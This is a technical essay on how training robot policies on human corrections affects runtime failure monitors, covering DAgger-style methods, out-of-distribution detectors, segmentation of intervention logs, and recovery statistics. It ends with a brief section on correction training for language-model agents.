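# Should recovery and intervention states count as in-distribution for safety monitors?

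## What correction data are and what a monitor compares them with

Many robots now learn their tasks by imitation. People steer the robot through a task tens or hundreds of times, and a training program uses the recordings to fit a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The robot then runs on the policy alone. Because policies make mistakes, engineers often add a monitor, a separate system that checks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. When people correct the policy's mistakes and then train it on the corrections, engineers have to decide whether the monitor should treat the corrected situations as normal, suspect, or something in between.

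For example, a robot arm tries to pick up a cup, but its gripper closes beside the handle. A person takes control, backs the arm up to where it was before the attempt, lines it up again and completes the grasp. This period of human control is an intervention, and the record of it becomes training data for the next version of the policy. When the new policy later misses a cup in the same way, it starts to back the arm up as the person did. Whether the monitor should raise an alarm is debatable, because the policy has learned what to do here but the robot has still missed the cup.

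The case is close to real practice. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, had a two-armed robot pack takeout boxes. When the policy failed to scoop up a burger with a spatula, an operator pulled the arm back to a familiar position and scooped again. They repeatedly ran the policy, collected such interventions and retrained it. Each intervention has a part that brings the robot back (recovery) and a part that moves the task forward (correction), and the states in both parts are the correction states. However, a record of a failure may not explain it. In a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the running example of a robot that misses its grasp of a cup, an event that shows the outcome but not the cause. The robot may have had an old estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip, or moved too late.

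### Why people collect corrections

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning. For each recorded observation, the training program adjusts the policy until its output matches what the demonstrator did. The policy gets no training on states the demonstrator never visited. Once it runs alone, a small error takes the arm slightly off the demonstrated path. The next observation is then slightly unlike the recordings, so the next action is less reliable and the arm drifts further. This process is called compounding error. It arises from distribution shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it runs.

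*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that shows how much the mismatch can matter. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 out of a possible 100. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, about one run in ten contains a mistake. In the worst case, a mistake ruins the whole run at a cost of 100, which averages to 10 per run. On some problems, the extra cost does grow in proportion to T²ε.

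The better bound requires measuring ε, the rate of disagreement with the expert, on the states that the policy itself visits. The excess cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 1, the same T and ε give 0.1 instead of 10. But u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be repaired (the cup falls and breaks), and then the bound is 10 again. An ε of 0.001 is also presumably harder to achieve on the policy's own states, because they include unusual ones.

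To get a low error rate on its own states, a policy needs expert labels there. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed for collecting them:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run it and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole, and go back to step 2.

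The formal guarantee adds a constant to uTε. It holds for a well-behaved loss function, with unlimited samples in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same contrast between quadratic and linear growth to language-model agents, with a teacher policy as the expert.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain behaviour cloning can also reach linear growth in T if training uses the logarithmic loss, one set of parameters serves every time step, and the expert is deterministic and lies within the class of policies the program can learn. Robots tend not to fit this setting well. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous quantities such as velocities,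 a smooth deterministic policy can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own.

Common design choices make the result less severe, including action chunking, in which the policy commits to several steps at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives worst-case growth of 2^H over H steps for a policy that sees only the present state and picks one action. For a policy that fits the demonstrator well over chunks of k actions, the bound is of order (k+1)^(H/k). Over twenty steps, the first bound is about a million, and the second is roughly 1,300 with chunks of five. A real arm is unlikely to reach either figure, but the bounds may help explain why robotics groups kept collecting corrections after the theoretical gap between cloning and DAgger had narrowed.

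People rarely run DAgger in its original form on robots. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, and people then find it hard to give useful corrections. In the HG-DAgger variant, the person decides when to take over and hands control back once the robot is safe. This produces records like the one in the cup example.

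States like these are scarce in ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes and a correction in 16.58%. An intervention record therefore adds needed training data, but it consists largely of states that are rare in the demonstrations a monitor is built on.

### From an observation to an alarm

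*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor built for policies of this kind. It is a good example because each of its steps is explicit. The policy's own encoder first turns the camera images into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which two neural networks then process. One network has random weights that never change. The other has learned to reproduce the random network's output, but only on observations from successful runs. The two outputs therefore differ more when an observation is unfamiliar, and the size of the difference is the novelty score.

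FIPER adds up the scores over a short window and compares the sum with a threshold. It uses a window because a policy can often get past a single strange frame. It sets the threshold from a calibration set of successful runs, high enough that only a small, chosen share of such runs would cross it.

The successful runs used to train the second network are FIPER's reference data, the recorded states that a monitor treats as normal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) means only that a state is unlike the reference data by a stated measure and threshold. The same state can be OOD or in-distribution depending on the data, measure and threshold used.

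Unlike an OOD detector of this sort, a failure classifier needs examples of failure to learn from. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A small network takes the policy's internal features as input and learns a failure score from many runs. Each run is labeled only "succeeded" or "failed", so nobody has to mark the moment when it went wrong. The threshold again comes from successful runs, but a high score indicates likely failure rather than unfamiliarity.

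The gap between the OOD detectors and the classifier depends on how familiar the task is. The *SAFE* experiments scored detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, averaged over four pairings of a policy with a simulated benchmark. On tasks that had supplied training runs, the two-network method scored 74.6, another OOD detector called LogpZO scored 79.7, and one version of the classifier scored 81.4. On new tasks, the scores were 66.0, 71.0 and 78.0. The classifier's lead over LogpZO grew from 1.7 points to 7.0 on the new tasks, where unfamiliarity no longer implied trouble.

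*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports even weaker results for OOD detectors on π0.5, a recent vision-language-action policy. Five of the detectors reached balanced accuracies between about 0.54 and 0.64 on seen tasks, where guessing would score 0.5.

Römer and colleagues had expected something like this. Not every OOD observation leads to failure, so FIPER raises an alarm only when uncertainty in the policy's proposed actions also crosses its own threshold. A policy can also fail while its observations look in-distribution. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, defines failure detection as judging, from the run so far, whether the policy will fail if it carries on. Agia wants to catch failures that include runs in which the robot stalls while its actions stay consistent. A robot stalled in front of a cup may have a view much like the ones in its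 demonstrations.

### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

Someone building a monitor can mean at least three things by asking whether a state is in-distribution, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

In one sense, a state is in-distribution if the policy's training included states like it. This can be checked directly against the training set. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to scoop rice, partly on recordings of people taking over. They then measured each new observation's Mahalanobis distance from the training set of the policy in use. This is the distance from the average of the data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. The measure picked up trouble in one trial, when the weakest policy moved the spoon outside the bowl and got stuck. That policy's distance peaked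 at around 160, while the best policy's stayed below 100 throughout.

But a policy that has something to copy may not copy it well. The best policy, trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers, moved an average of 49.2 grams of rice per trial, while a policy trained on 60 plain demonstrations moved 41.0 grams. Their distance profiles looked much alike and so gave little indication of this difference, though ten trials per policy are too few to measure it precisely.

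Finding out whether the policy usually succeeds from such a state requires starting it there and letting it run. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation. It took states from the middle of runs that had gone off course, rebuilt each one by replaying the recorded actions, and gave a policy control with a full new step budget. On LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from normal starting positions and 48.00% from the off-course states. For π0.5 the figures were 94.17% and 64.40%. The test included only states of medium difficulty, from which four reference policies succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials, so the drop does not show how hard a typical mishap is. It does show that a near-perfect success rate from the usual start is a poor guide to how a policy will do in the middle of a run that has gone wrong.

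Whether a policy can recover also depends on both the policy and the state. On RoboTwin, the benchmark's other platform, policies recovered from states in their own earlier runs 15% to 20% of the time, while other policies recovered from the same groups of states 58% to 70% of the time. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because the states came from runs in which the source policy had failed. Even so, a result for one version of a policy can't be assumed to hold for the next without a new test.

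"In-distribution" can also mean that a state looks like part of a normal run. FIPER's novelty score comes closest to this sense, because its reference data are successful runs of the policy, not the policy's training data. By this definition, whether recovery and intervention states count as in-distribution depends on which runs people agree to call normal.

In the cup example, the gripper closes on air and the arm begins to back away. The new policy's training set includes that moment, paired with the person's action. Suppose the set holds only a handful of such moments among thousands of ordinary steps, and the policy gets the cup from there in four tries out of ten. These numbers are invented, but the results of Li and colleagues don't make them implausible. The policy then does not usually succeed from this state, even though it was trained on it. The state is also not a normal part of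 a run, because when a run goes as intended the gripper closes once, on the cup.

The same camera image therefore gets one yes and two noes. A monitor that uses the training set as its reference data would probably raise no alarm, while an accurate failure classifier would raise one. A monitor that compares the state with clean, unassisted runs would also raise an alarm, because the state differs from those runs, and it would keep doing so even if the policy later learned to rescue the grasp nine times out of ten. A few seconds later, when the arm hovers above the cup as in any demonstration, all three answers may be yes. This is a good reason to split an intervention record into segments before deciding how to treat it.

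Predicting a failure correctly is a separate problem from determining whether intervention would help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a loose grasp that drops a block out of easy reach.

### Why retraining forces a choice

Before anyone retrains the policy on corrections, the three meanings of "in-distribution" mostly agree. The policy has learned from demonstrations, a normal run looks like a demonstration, and the policy tends to fail away from the demonstrated paths. Demonstrations used as the monitor's reference data are therefore a fair stand-in for all three. The agreement is imperfect, as the few recoveries in DROID show, but it is close enough that people can say "in-distribution" without specifying which meaning they intend.

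After the first round of retraining, the training set deliberately includes missed grasps, but the data the monitor treats as normal need not include them. Whoever maintains the monitor makes that choice, even if only by accepting a default. Ingelhag and colleagues measured distance against each policy's own training set, so takeovers counted as normal once a policy had learned from them. The moments just before each takeover, when the policy was still in control and heading toward failure, also counted as normal, because their recorder keeps the latest observations in a buffer and saves them with the intervention.

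Hu and colleagues kept the older meaning of "familiar", which covers only the initial round of demonstrations. Their operators steer the arm back using a heatmap of where the grippers went in those demonstrations. The heatmap is a guide for people, not a monitor, but it uses the same definition. The place where the spatula missed the burger can lie outside the heatmap even after the policy has trained on recovering from that miss.

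## Splitting an intervention record into labelled segments

Software can record when a person takes control of a robot, but someone still has to decide where in the log the mistake started and where backing up ended and progress began. Those decisions determine which states a monitor can later treat as normal.

### What to store

The data-collection program of Hu and colleagues stores three things at each step: the state, the action, and a flag for whether a person was in control. That is enough to retrain a policy. Someone building a monitor needs a fuller log:

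- the raw observation, because an embedding from one version of the policy may be useless with the next
- the action the robot carried out and, during an intervention, the action the policy would have taken
- who was in control, and whether anyone was watching when the policy was
- the version of the policy
- the operator
- the outcome of the run, including whether a person helped and whether someone cut it short.

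Many systems stop querying the policy once a person takes over, so the policy's proposals are easily lost. The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) keeps querying it on the same schedule throughout. The policy version can be recorded once for a whole batch. For example, *rby1-fold-v1.1* (2026), a public set of 40 T-shirt-folding runs, lists the policy that was running when people collected the corrections. People then edited those runs by hand, and anyone who edits runs this way should keep an untouched copy.

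The policy's training set is a poor substitute for the log. When a run contains an intervention, Hu and colleagues train only on the steps under human control, which leaves out the failing grasp that prompted the takeover. The rice-scooping system of Ingelhag and colleagues is an exception because it saved such moments.

### Cutting up one run

Suppose the run with the cup lasts 300 steps, numbered 0 to 299. At step 120 the gripper starts to go to the wrong place. A person takes over at step 140, backs the arm up until step 170, completes the grasp by step 220 and hands control back. The policy then carries the cup to a shelf. An engineer can cut the run in four steps:

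1. Find the changes of control. The flag changes at 140 and 220, so steps 140–219 are the intervention.
2. Split the intervention where the arm is back in a familiar earlier state. Steps 140–169 are the recovery segment and steps 170–219 are the correction segment.
3. Look back from the takeover for the start of the trouble. Steps 120–139 are the pre-intervention segment, in which the policy is still acting but already failing.
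4. Label the policy's other steps. Steps 0–119 are ordinary autonomous running, and steps 220–299 are resumed autonomy.

The engineer labels resumed autonomy separately because the policy now starts from a situation a person set up. If the person takes over again, the engineer repeats the procedure on the steps after 220.

Only the changes of control can be read straight from the log. The other two boundaries, at 170 and 120, depend on definitions.

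### Where recovery ends and correction begins

Hu and colleagues define recovery and correction segments by the state they end in, regardless of the path taken to reach it. Suppose the original demonstrations last until time H, and a person takes over at time t and acts for k steps. Those k steps are a recovery segment if the state at t + k lies within the distribution of states that the demonstrations visit from time 0 to t, and a correction segment if it lies within the distribution they visit from t + 1 to H.

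If the engineer applies the definition to the whole intervention in the cup run, it counts as a single correction, because the robot ends up holding the cup. The engineer has to find the turning point at step 170 first and then apply the definition to each part.

Using clock time can also produce the wrong label. By step 140 the robot has wasted 20 steps on a bad grasp, and a demonstrator may have been holding the cup by step 130. If the person now steers the gripper straight onto the handle, the arm ends in a state that the demonstrations visit before step 140. Read literally, the definition makes this a recovery, although the person only moved the task forward. It is safer to replace t with the point in the demonstrations that matches the robot's progress on the task. Some interventions will end in a state that no demonstration visits, and these need their own label.

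Hu and colleagues also give their operators two rules, and both change what the log contains. One is to recover first and then correct. Without it, operators tend to push the task forward from wherever the robot is. In a simulated assembly task, the group labelled every intervention frame as recovery or correction over four rounds. With the rule, the ratio of recovery to correction frames stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. The cup run, with 30 recovery steps and 50 correction steps, would fit in that range. Without the rule, they report ratios of 1:3 and 1:10, and the share of recovery frames fell sharply in later rounds. Someone building a monitor from such a log would have few recovery states to examine, especially from the later rounds.

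The other rule is to end the run as soon as the intervention is over. Hu and colleagues reason that later stages would otherwise start from states that the person and the policy produced together, which the policy may not reach on its own. Under this rule the cup run stops at step 220 and has no resumed autonomy, so we can't tell from the log whether the policy would have coped with the situation it was handed. The run also has no real outcome. The person completed the grasp, but nobody put the cup on the shelf, so the accurate entry is "ended by rule", since either "succeeded" or "failed" would be a guess.

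A coarser division is enough for some purposes. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) turned 10 human interventions into 1,000 synthetic ones by replaying the human part with objects in new positions. It split each run into robot "mistake" segments and human "recovery" segments, which can alternate several times within one stage of a task. In the cup run, the "mistake" would be steps 0–139, of which 120 were fine, and the "recovery" would be steps 140–219, including the 50 that Hu and colleagues would call correction. These coarse labels do little harm in IntervenGen, because it trains only on the part from the recovery onward. But a monitor trained on them would learn to treat the robot's normal reach for the cup as a mistake.

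Hoque and colleagues used contact detection to decide when the policy had gone wrong in a new synthetic run. This signal isn't delayed by human reaction time, but it would probably miss a gripper that closes without grasping anything.

### How far back the mistake goes

A common shortcut is to assume that trouble starts a fixed number of steps before every takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, used 15 steps. Their operator took about two seconds to react on average, in which time the robot carried out roughly 15 actions. In the cup run the true figure is 20, and other windows go wrong as follows:

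| Window before takeover | Steps marked bad | Bad steps labelled good | Good steps labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 130–139 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 120–139 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 steps | 100–139 | 0 | 20 |

The 20-step window fits exactly only because this operator happened to take 20 steps to react. If a more cautious operator had taken over at step 125, the window would have covered steps 105–124, which are 15 good steps and 5 bad ones. If a more patient operator had taken over at step 170, it would have covered steps 150–169 and left 30 bad steps labelled good.

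Whether it is worse for the window to be too long or too short depends on how the labels are used. Liu and colleagues give pre-intervention steps no weight in training, so a window that is too long only throws away some good data. In training a failure classifier, those 20 good steps would be false examples of failure. If the window is too short and the steps labelled good go into a monitor's reference data, ten steps of a failing grasp go in with them.

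Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ran into this problem in simulated driving, where they tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking the whole 30-step window as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the chosen window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps contained a mixture of good and bad states, and settled on calling a state good only if it lay outside the 30-step window.

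This suggests leaving some steps unlabelled. In the cup run, an engineer could mark the last 5 steps before the takeover as bad and leave the 25 before those unlabelled. Every remaining label would then be right, but 25 steps of labelled data would be lost. Even so, better labels may not be enough to train a good policy. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with their revised labels, and it still crashed or left its proper lane or road in every highway run. They blame the training method's assumption that states without an intervention are safe.

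That method is Expert Intervention Learning. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version of its rule that labels states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person hands control back. If "shortly" means 10 steps, the bad stretch of the cup run is steps 130–209, which includes the whole recovery. Liu and colleagues do nearly the opposite, treating every intervention step as high-quality data and weighting these steps to make up half of the training mix.

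The two treatments are compatible because one applies to states and the other to actions. A gripper beside the handle is in a bad position, but backing away is the right action. A single good-or-bad label can't record both facts, so a log meant for both a policy and a monitor should label the state and the action separately.

### What the labels leave out

Even a carefully segmented log records only when someone took over, and people take over for many reasons. Zhu and colleagues found that people delayed taking over without being prompted to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a slow mistake developing and waited to see whether the policy would recover.

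The researchers ask the operator to rate how late each intervention was, either afterwards or once all the data are in. On their four-point scale, 1 means the policy had made a minor mistake, and 4 means it had already crashed or the person could no longer prevent a crash. A program then pairs stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, and learns to penalize actions so that the first kind scores worse. It uses a pair only if the stretch without a takeover has the same or a lower rating, because an operator who was slower to step in might have let worse driving pass. With these ratings, the highway policy crashed or left its proper lane or road in 34% of runs. When the researchers instead used the delay they had asked operators to aim for, the figure was 58%. The ratings are crude, but they seem to provide information that the time of the takeover does not.

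There may also be no single step at which the error begins. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) logged eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, and estimated the value of each state and action with a separately trained reference policy. By this estimate, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not a person stepped in. People tended to take over after progress had levelled off or reversed. When a model based on recent progress predicted an intervention, it was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 8.4% for random guessing at the human intervention rate. Recent progress evidently leaves much of why people intervene unexplained.

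The same logs give reason not to treat everything the person does as correct. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of intervention segments moved the robot further from finishing the task. Some of those segments were presumably poor steering, but others may have been deliberate backing up, which is why it matters where a segment ends.

Operators also differ in caution. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per recording by giving the robot a new waypoint. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who more often gave the robot time to free itself. When the researchers continued the simulation, the area the robot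 covered after a novice's intervention did not differ significantly from the area it covered when left alone. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without human intervention. There were only five experienced operators, but since everyone saw the same robot behaviour, the differences in timing must have come from the people. A log that mixes operators without identifying them will therefore contain different standards for what counts as bad robot behaviour.

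Some operators take over for convenience, like the experienced operator in that study who stepped in to save time and said afterwards that the robot would probably have recovered on its own. Other takeovers are scheduled. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator does the whole task by hand for the first three to five runs, before the robot has had a chance to make a mistake. After that, if the robot strays badly, the operator lets it continue until time runs out. A program that labels takeovers as errors and treats the robot's behaviour as acceptable whenever nobody intervenes would mislabel both phases.

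Takeovers can also come before any mistake. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, operators see the movement the policy is about to make and can take over in response. The steps before such a takeover may all be good, in which case any pre-intervention window would mislabel them. Handing control back is more informative here than in most systems, because the operator inspects the latest prediction before doing so and the program records that prediction as accepted.

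In most logs, the absence of an intervention means much less. The operator may have been looking elsewhere, or there may have been no operator, for example because the monitor never called one. *MILE* (2025) points out that earlier methods learned from the absence of an intervention without modelling why the person did not intervene. If nobody was watching, how the run ended may be the only evidence. Zhu and colleagues automatically gave the worst delay rating to unsupervised runs that ended in a crash or off the road.

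An older approach has people rate the parts they don't correct. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) gave the operator a button as well as the controls. Each step is labelled 1 by default. If the robot is doing badly and the operator can't easily fix it, they press the button, which sets the label to 0 until the next press. Corrected steps get a weight equal to the current ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps, so that the uncorrected steps don't outweigh the few corrections. Each step counts in training in proportion to its label, so steps labelled 0 have no effect.

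Twelve people tried the system in simulation after five minutes of practice. They used the 0 label on 1% to 7% of steps, and less skilled people used it more. It was useful when the robot had pushed an object out of reach, or when its arm had twisted into a position that a beginner couldn't undo. A log of takeovers alone would not show these problems. But the label defaults to 1, so a distracted operator approves whatever the robot does. Starting from "unrated" would avoid this, though people would have to press the button much more often.

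## What training on corrections changes in the policy

The same labelled intervention log produces quite different policies depending on which steps the policy learns from and how much weight each step gets. These choices matter to whoever builds the monitor because they affect how often the new policy makes mistakes, backs up and tries again.

### Which steps to keep

HG-DAgger adds only the human-controlled steps to the demonstrations and throws away everything the policy did. This seems cautious, since the policy's steps include its mistakes. But they also include whatever it did well on the way to the places where it needed help. Without those steps, the retrained policy may behave differently and start making mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, made this argument and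 proposed keeping the policy's steps while giving the interventions more weight. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), draws its training examples from

q(s, a) ∝ α ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a)

Here ρ_I(s, a) is how often state s and action a occur together in the intervention steps, and ρ_R(s, a) is how often they do in the remaining steps. The weight α is the number of remaining steps divided by the number of intervention steps, so each group supplies half of the training examples. In the cup run, where a person controlled 80 of the 300 steps, α would be 220/80, or 2.75.

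Liu and colleagues refined this in 2022 with a system called Sirius. It sorts steps into four classes and gives each step in class c the weight

w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the data that the class really makes up and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. They set P* to one half for interventions and to zero for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the policy's ordinary steps fill the rest. IWR, by their account, lumps demonstrations in with the policy's own steps, which reduces the influence of the demonstrations.

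Suppose a log of 10,000 steps has 3,000 from demonstrations, 5,500 from ordinary autonomous running, 500 from pre-intervention segments and 1,000 from interventions. The three methods would divide the training as follows:

| Class of step | Share of log | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 30% | 75% | 16.7% | 30% |
| Ordinary autonomous | 55% | 0% | 30.6% | 20% |
| Pre-intervention | 5% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
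| Intervention | 10% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Sirius weights each intervention step five times as heavily as a demonstration step. IWR keeps the failing grasps, which make up a little under 3% of training. When Liu and colleagues varied the intervention share on two simulated tasks, success was highest at a share of one half. Success also fell when they treated pre-intervention steps as ordinary ones.

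The cleanest evidence that the choice of steps matters comes from an experiment in which Mandlekar and colleagues trained several methods on the same logs. A simulated robot had to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring, and it succeeded 58.0% of the time after 30 demonstrations. An operator then used HG-DAgger for three rounds. Training on the resulting log, HG-DAgger reached 75.3%, keeping every step without reweighting reached 80.0%, and IWR reached 87.3%. Each figure averages only three training runs, which varied by several points, but IWR did best on all three threading logs the group tried. On a coffee-making task with three operators, IWR reached 85.6% and HG-DAgger 69.6% when trained on the same logs.

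Parts of these recipes are still in use. *RoboPocket* (2026), a system for correcting policies with a phone, draws half of each training batch from demonstrations and half from new corrections. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) always retrains on demonstrations and corrections together. It logs rejected correction attempts and retries but leaves them out of training, so its log contains misses the policy was never trained on.

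Some newer methods also train on what the policy would have done. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* pairs each movement the policy proposed during a takeover (the rejected movement) with the movement the robot actually made next (the executed one). Training penalizes the policy by −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is its imitation error on the rejected movement minus its error on the executed one. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds to Δ. The penalty is small when the policy fits the executed movement much better than the rejected one.

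The results of this kind of training can depend heavily on how people collect the corrections. The group recorded some runs in which the operator reacted to what the robot was doing, and others in which the operator previewed the robot's planned movement and stepped in before an error. With five previewed runs, the preference method matched or beat ordinary imitation on all four tasks. With three reactive and two previewed runs, ordinary imitation succeeded 60%, 52%, 36% and 60% of the time, while the preference method succeeded 16%, 20%, 0% and 12% of the time from the same recordings. On three of the tasks, the preference method did worse than the policy had before any corrections. Each figure comes from 25 trials, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

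An engineer can also leave the original policy alone and train a separate model that adjusts its actions, as *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) does. The adjustments were active for 8.5% of time steps in a marker-insertion task and 21.3% in a cup-stacking task. Two directions of movement across the arm's seven joints accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the human corrections in both tasks, so the adjustments could be simple. Using a separate model should keep most of the robot's behaviour as it was, whereas retraining the whole policy can change what the robot does in any situation.

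### Training a policy to try again

Hu and colleagues kept the training method and changed the data that people record. Their operators back the robot up to a familiar state before correcting it, which produces many more recoveries than ordinary demonstrations contain. The policy then learns by plain imitation from demonstrations, steps that a human controlled, and any run the policy completed without help.

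Those unassisted successes make the training set inconsistent. It excludes a missed grasp if a person takes over, but includes the miss if the policy backs up and succeeds on its own, because the whole run goes in. After a few rounds, the policy may have trained on a fair number of its own failed attempts.

Hu and colleagues expect recovery to be easier to learn than the task itself. An attempt to put a shirt on a hanger can start with the shirt in many positions on the table and the hanger almost anywhere above it, but only a few final positions count as success. Backing up therefore takes less precision than inserting the hanger, and a policy that can back up reliably gets several chances at the difficult part.

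The experiments covered three real tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a snap-on lid, and packing a burger into a takeout box. A fourth task, assembling blocks, was simulated. Each evaluation used 60 trials for a real task and 100 for the simulated one. The method consistently outperformed HG-DAgger on the real tasks. Shirt hanging was the only real task on which it was compared with simply collecting more demonstrations, because collecting them was so expensive.

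On that task, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75.0% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took about 89 hours. Another, GR-3, had reached roughly 63.6% with 116 hours. Hu and colleagues base their claim of a tenfold reduction in data on this comparison, though by these figures the reduction is 18- to 23-fold.

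This comparison is rough. The three systems used different robots, the 89 hours assume one minute per demonstration, and the GR-3 success rate comes from measuring the height of a bar in a published diagram. When Hu and colleagues ran everything on their own robot, they found a saving of at least twofold over collecting more demonstrations. That figure is less striking but a much better guide to what others could expect. Their success rate is also uncertain, since 47 successes in 60 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 87%. An uncut recording on their project page shows 48 successes in 60.

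The most relevant result for a monitor is that better policies made more recoveries in their successful runs. Hu and colleagues counted these recoveries for policies from successive rounds and found that the success rate rose roughly linearly with the average number. They compare this to language models that solve more problems when they spend longer reasoning and backtracking. The later policies had also trained on more data of other kinds, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recoveries. In the simulated task, these policies' successful runs also tended to last longer than those of policies trained by the other methods, so a monitor that treats a slow run as a failing one could raise more false alarms after this kind of training.

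### How many successful runs contain a recovery

Suppose a policy grasps the cup on half of its attempts. After a miss, it gets back to a good starting position 90% of the time, and it can retry up to three times. Its chances of succeeding are:

- on the first attempt, 0.5
- after one recovery, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225
- after two recoveries, 0.225 × 0.45 ≈ 0.101
- after three recoveries, 0.101 × 0.45 ≈ 0.046.

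The factor 0.45 is the chance of missing again and then recovering. Retrying raises the policy's success rate from 50% to about 87%. About 43% of the successful runs (0.372/0.872) contain at least one recovery, so a monitor that flags every recovery would interrupt that share of the runs that were going to succeed. If it raised its alarm as soon as the policy began its first recovery, about 74% of its alarms would come on runs that the policy would have completed.

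The chance of eventual success falls from 74% after one miss to 65% after two and 45% after three, because fewer retries remain. The gripper may look the same each time it closes on air, so a monitor that sees only the current image can't tell these situations apart.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to work. In practice, a failed grasp may knock the cup over, or the policy may repeat the same mistake. If attempts after the first succeed only 30% of the time, total success falls to 77%, and the share of successes that include a recovery falls to 35%.

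A more accurate policy needs fewer recoveries. With 90% success per attempt, only 9% of successful runs on a one-stage task would contain one. But the share is higher for longer tasks. If a task has five such stages, about 38% of successful runs would contain at least one recovery.

Real policies can also make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* reports 214 of these in 120 successful runs by policies trained on reactive corrections, compared with 21 in 120 for policies trained on previewed ones. The amount of correction data doesn't explain the difference. In towel folding with ten demonstrations, corrections made up about 40% of the training steps in both conditions, yet there were 24 of these movements in ten runs with reactive corrections and none in ten with previewed ones. Reactive corrections often begin with backing up, and the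 policies seem to have learned to back up without learning when it was necessary. My cup calculation doesn't include these movements, so a monitor that flags anything resembling a recovery could do worse than 43%.

### Corrections for language-model agents

Errors also compound for language-model agents when a task takes many turns. The best evidence that corrections help comes from *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, in which a larger model taught 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to fix bugs in real software projects.

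On each turn, a program chose at random whether the student or the teacher would act, and the student acted more often as training went on. On every turn, the teacher also gave the action it would have taken, and the student trained on those actions. Because the choice was random, a switch to the teacher, unlike a human takeover, is not evidence that the student had just made a mistake.

The students then attempted 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems:

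| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

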